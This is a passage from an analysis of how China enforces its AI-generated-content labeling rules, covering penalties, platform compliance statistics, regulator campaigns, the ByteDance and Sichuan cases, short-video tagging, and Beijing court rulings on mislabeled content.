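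The ban on forgery also covers putting an AI label on genuine content. A company that wanted to discredit a real photograph of an accident at its factory could add a false metadata label, which could lead a platform to announce that the picture was AI-generated. Article 6 doesn't require the platform to question a label that clearly marks content as AI-generated, and it provides no appeal procedure for the photographer. A secure signature in the reserved field could expose the forgery, but only if generators routinely used one and platforms could check it.

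## Enforcement and results since September 2025

According to a summary by the law firm CMS, the Draft Measures reserved punishment for violations with serious consequences. Article 13 of the Final Measures has no such threshold, so regulators can act on a missing label even if nobody was deceived. However, the article sets no fines, and the Cyberspace Administration of China and the other agencies must apply existing laws and regulations.

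Those rules mostly refer to other laws. Article 22 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in 2022, leaves penalties to other laws and calls for heavier penalties when the consequences are serious. Serious harm therefore still affects the size of a penalty, though regulators can now act without it. Where no law sets a penalty, Article 21 of the 2023 generative AI measures lets agencies warn or publicly criticize a provider and order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

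The clearest fine for a missing label comes from Article 31 of the 2022 algorithm recommendation rules. A platform that discovers unlabeled synthetic content and passes it on without a label can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The fine applies only if the platform refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are serious, and only if no higher law sets a penalty.

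Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 allow much larger fines. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, a company that fails to stop or remove prohibited information can face a fine of up to 2 million yuan (about $290,000) and the shutdown of its app in severe cases under Article 69. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) gives 10 million yuan as the law's new maximum for serious violations.

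It is less clear when these fines apply to labels, because unlabeled content isn't automatically prohibited. A platform probably risks a fine under Article 69 for leaving up an AI-generated video of an invented earthquake, but probably not for missing a label on a cartoon. The Library of Congress (2026) describes the law's new article on AI as a promise of state support for research, training data and computing power, which doesn't settle the question. The law also requires network products and services to meet mandatory national standards (*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, English translation by Georgetown University's CSET, 2026). This is a more likely basis for fines over missing labels, because GB 45438-2025 is one of those standards.

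### What companies did

Several large platforms announced new labeling features around 1 September 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *China's top social media platforms take steps to comply* (2025). WeChat told creators to declare AI-generated content and told readers to use their own judgment about posts without a notice. Douyin said it would check metadata when users declared nothing. Weibo added a button for reporting other people's unlabeled AI content, which the Measures don't require. Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao began adding visible and hidden labels to text, images and video.

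To comply with the rules, the AI company Zhipu adds a disclaimer to text that users copy from its Qingyan chatbot, according to a Caixin Global digest labeled "AI generated". Article 4 covers functions for copying, downloading and exporting content, but a disclaimer in copied text helps only if the user leaves it in.

In February 2026 Yu Yonghe, the CAC bureau head, wrote that mainstream services had "largely complied." His article, translated by Geopolitechs, gives preliminary totals for the first four months:

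- Generation services such as Doubao and DeepSeek labeled more than 150 billion pieces of content.
- They gave users more than 1 billion files containing labels.
- Dissemination platforms such as Douyin and Weibo added notices to more than 220 million pieces of content.

That is about one platform notice for every 680 labeled items, or 0.15%. Platforms didn't necessarily miss the rest, because most of the 150 billion items were probably chatbot replies that nobody posted. China had 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, according to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026), so 150 billion items in four months is only about two per user per day.

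The 1 billion files are closer to what people could have posted, and 220 million is 22% of them. This isn't a detection rate either, because many files never leave the user's phone and others appear in several posts. Some notices also cover content from foreign generators or are based only on a user's declaration. To measure detection, a researcher would need to upload a known set of AI-generated files and count how many received a notice.

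Yu also cites a survey by the secretariat of TC260, the committee that wrote the practice guides. One month after the rules took effect, 76.4% of respondents said they had clearly noticed more labels, and 60% said the labels alerted them and helped them identify AI-generated content. Yu doesn't say how many people responded or how the committee chose them, so the results may not represent Chinese internet users.

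Even with a good sample, the survey would show only what people think of labels. To test whether labels make people less likely to believe a false story, researchers would have to show similar groups the same story with and without a label. Yu says the system has narrowed the space for false information but gives no before-and-after figures.

### From warnings to a national campaign

Regulators began penalizing apps within three months. On 25 November 2025 the CAC announced warnings, correction orders and removals from app stores, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*.

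In February 2026 the CAC reported penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabeled AI content. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) lists fabricated stories and the impersonation of public figures among the violations, so the total includes posts that platforms might have removed anyway. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an entry in an international incident database, gives a much higher number of accounts, but it is a weaker source because its summary is AI-generated.

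A broader campaign against AI misuse started in April 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China published results for the first phase in July, and Xinhua published results for the second phase in September (*中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作*, 2026).

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Unregistered AI models, weak safety filters, data poisoning, missing labels | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors |
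| Items removed | More than 6 million | More than 5.61 million |
| Accounts penalized | More than 26,000 | More than 49,000 |
| Websites, apps and other AI products penalized | More than 14,000 | More than 2,400 |

Data poisoning means planting bad material in the data that AI systems learn from. These totals cover all kinds of AI misuse, and neither statement includes a count of cases involving labels. Labeling was one of several targets in phase one, but none of the seven groups of example cases from phase two is mainly about missing labels. The groups include fake disaster footage, face-swapped celebrities and violent cartoons aimed at children. A label might have made the disaster footage less deceptive, but the regulator would still have objected to the cartoons.

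The campaign strengthened app stores' checks, which Article 7 requires only before an app is listed or launched. In phase one, Huawei added a labeling check to its app store's review. In phase two, Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo retested samples of apps already in their stores. Retesting could catch labeling systems that are documented but don't work in practice, though Xinhua doesn't say whether the retests covered labels.

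#### ByteDance's three products

On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced action against three ByteDance products for failing to label AI-generated content effectively. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) identifies them as the video editor Jianying, known abroad as CapCut; Maoxiang, an app for creating and talking to AI characters; and Jimeng, an image and video generator. The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the generative AI measures and the labeling rules.

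Local regulators summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalized the staff responsible. Chen and Cash of Reuters note that the statement gave no details of these measures. They don't mention a fine, and neither does Jiang or TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). The reports also don't specify which labels were missing. This matters most for Jianying, a video editor, because people often use such tools to combine filmed and generated material, and the standard sets no threshold for mixed work.

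The action casts some doubt on Yu's account of compliance. Less than three months earlier, he had cited Doubao, another ByteDance product, as an example of labeling at scale, but a company that labels billions of chatbot replies can still fail to label content from its other apps.

#### The Sichuan mini-program

A smaller case is better documented. In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China described an unnamed company in Sichuan whose mini-program, a small app that runs inside WeChat, offered AI chat and image generation. Inspectors found that it:

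- added no explicit labels to generated content
- wrote no implicit labels into file metadata
- added no explicit labels to exported content
- had not completed a required security assessment

In the Sichuan case, the regulator ordered the mini-program offline under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, the Final Measures and the rules on security assessments. The company had skipped the security assessment as well as the labels, so it is unclear whether missing labels alone would have led to a shutdown. In the same notice, a Jiangsu company that ran two AI websites without the assessment received only a warning, an order to correct the problem and strict treatment of the staff responsible. The missing labels may explain the harsher result in Sichuan, but the two short case summaries leave out much that could have influenced the regulators.

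Six of the ten cases in the notice ended in fines, all for security or data protection failures. Neither of the two AI cases ended in a fine, though losing its only product could easily cost a small company more than a fine would. The reports on ByteDance mention no suspension of its three products.

### New labeling duties in 2026

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has since added a separate system for short videos. In March 2026, the CAC said that inconsistent labels across platforms were letting staged stories, marketing and AI-generated content mislead the public, according to *China's internet regulator announces new video standards* (Yang, 2026). Twelve platforms tested the system, and in May the CAC extended it to the rest.

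Users must now choose a tag before they can publish a short video. The six options are fictional or acted content, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted content, personal opinion, and "no label needed." Viewers don't see the last tag, which is meant for ordinary recordings of real life.

Article 10 of the Final Measures already required users to declare AI-generated content, but a user could forget. The new step prevents that, though users can still choose "no label needed" for a generated video. The categories also overlap. If a platform accepts only one tag, a company posting an AI-generated advertisement could choose "marketing" without disclosing the use of AI. The platform would still have to check the file's metadata, but that only helps if the metadata is still intact.

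In June, reporters from the state broadcaster CCTV tried the system on the 12 platforms that had tested it for the Cyberspace Administration of China. Ten platforms required a choice before publishing, but JD.com and Baidu's Baijiahao still let the reporters publish without one three months after the trial began.

By 10 July, platforms had removed more than 241,000 short videos for breaking the tagging rules, penalized more than 21,000 accounts, and corrected or added tags about 1.275 million times, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China. These figures provide little information about AI. The cases the agency publicized involved staged stories, such as people posing as delivery riders with small children, and its notice doesn't mention AI in any of them.

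It is unclear whether the visible label on AI videos has also changed. A commentary on the state news portal China.com.cn, *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线* (2026), says the label must now appear within the first three seconds and measure at least 5% of the picture's width. For a horizontal video of 1920 by 1080 pixels, that would be 96 pixels instead of the 54 in GB 45438-2025. CCTV's report on the May order gives neither figure, so the commentary may not describe a binding rule.

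Rules for humanlike AI services such as virtual companions added another duty on 15 July 2026. According to Mills, providers must tell users that they are interacting with an AI, which is separate from labeling the origin of content. A permanent "AI-generated" notice on a chat screen might meet both duties, but stating plainly that the other party isn't human would be safer. Yu has also promised labeling guides for AI agents and virtual humans. None of these replaces the Final Measures or GB 45438-2025.

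### What courts have decided

A Beijing court ruled in March 2026 against a user who posted AI-generated videos about a dead livestreaming host. The videos falsely claimed that the host depended on pills and alcohol and had to stream for 15 hours a day. The host's agency sued over the damage to its own reputation. According to China Daily, the court found that the user had neither labeled the videos nor cited sources, and it ordered the user to apologize and pay compensation.

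The missing label counted against the user, but the false claims would probably have been enough for liability even with a label. The court said users must check that AI-generated content is true before they publish it. *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, the article in a Beijing Institute of Technology journal that criticized the Measures, warns against giving labels too large a role in such disputes. It argues that it is legally hard to determine how a breach of the labeling duty relates to liability for harm caused by the content.

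The Beijing Internet Court has also dealt with the opposite problem, in which a platform treated a person's own work as unlabeled AI content. According to a November 2026 CCTV report, republished by 上游新闻 as *原创内容被判“AI生成未标识” 用户把平台告了*, a user it calls Xiao Tang posted a short written answer on a platform that required creators to label AI-generated content. The platform decided the answer contained such content, hid the answer and barred Tang from posting for a day. Tang appealed without success, then sued.

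The platform told the court that software had flagged the answer and a human reviewer had confirmed the result. It refused to explain how the software worked, saying this would reveal technical secrets.

Normally Tang would have had to prove authorship, for example with drafts. The court considered this unreasonable for a short answer written on the spot, which rarely leaves drafts. The platform controlled the software and its results, so the court expected it to provide evidence or a reasonable explanation, and did not accept a general claim of secrecy. The court accepted that the platform's contract with users allowed it to review posts for AI content, but found that it had breached the contract by penalizing Tang without a factual basis. It ordered the platform to restore the answer and delete the violation from its records.

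The case supports the journal article's criticism that the Measures lack remedies. The Measures provide no way to challenge a wrong decision, so Tang had to sue under contract law over a single short answer, and won. Article 6 requires only a notice that the content is suspected to be AI-generated. The platform imposed the harsher penalties, hiding the post and suspending the user, under its own rules.

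The case also illustrates the article's criticism that duties overlap. Users must declare AI-generated content, while platforms must act on any traces they find. The Measures don't specify who prevails when the two disagree, or how much evidence a platform needs. The court partly answered this by requiring the platform to justify its finding, but it didn't set an accuracy level for detectors, and other Chinese courts don't have to follow its decision.

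Zhao Changxin, a vice-president of the court, recommended that platforms give reasons for their decisions, offer a convenient way to appeal and match penalties to the seriousness of the violation. A platform that followed this advice could have settled Tang's complaint without a lawsuit.

The ruling would be less useful to a photographer whose genuine picture carries a forged metadata label, because the platform could easily cite the label to explain its notice. If someone else had posted the picture, the photographer might not have a contract with the platform to sue under.
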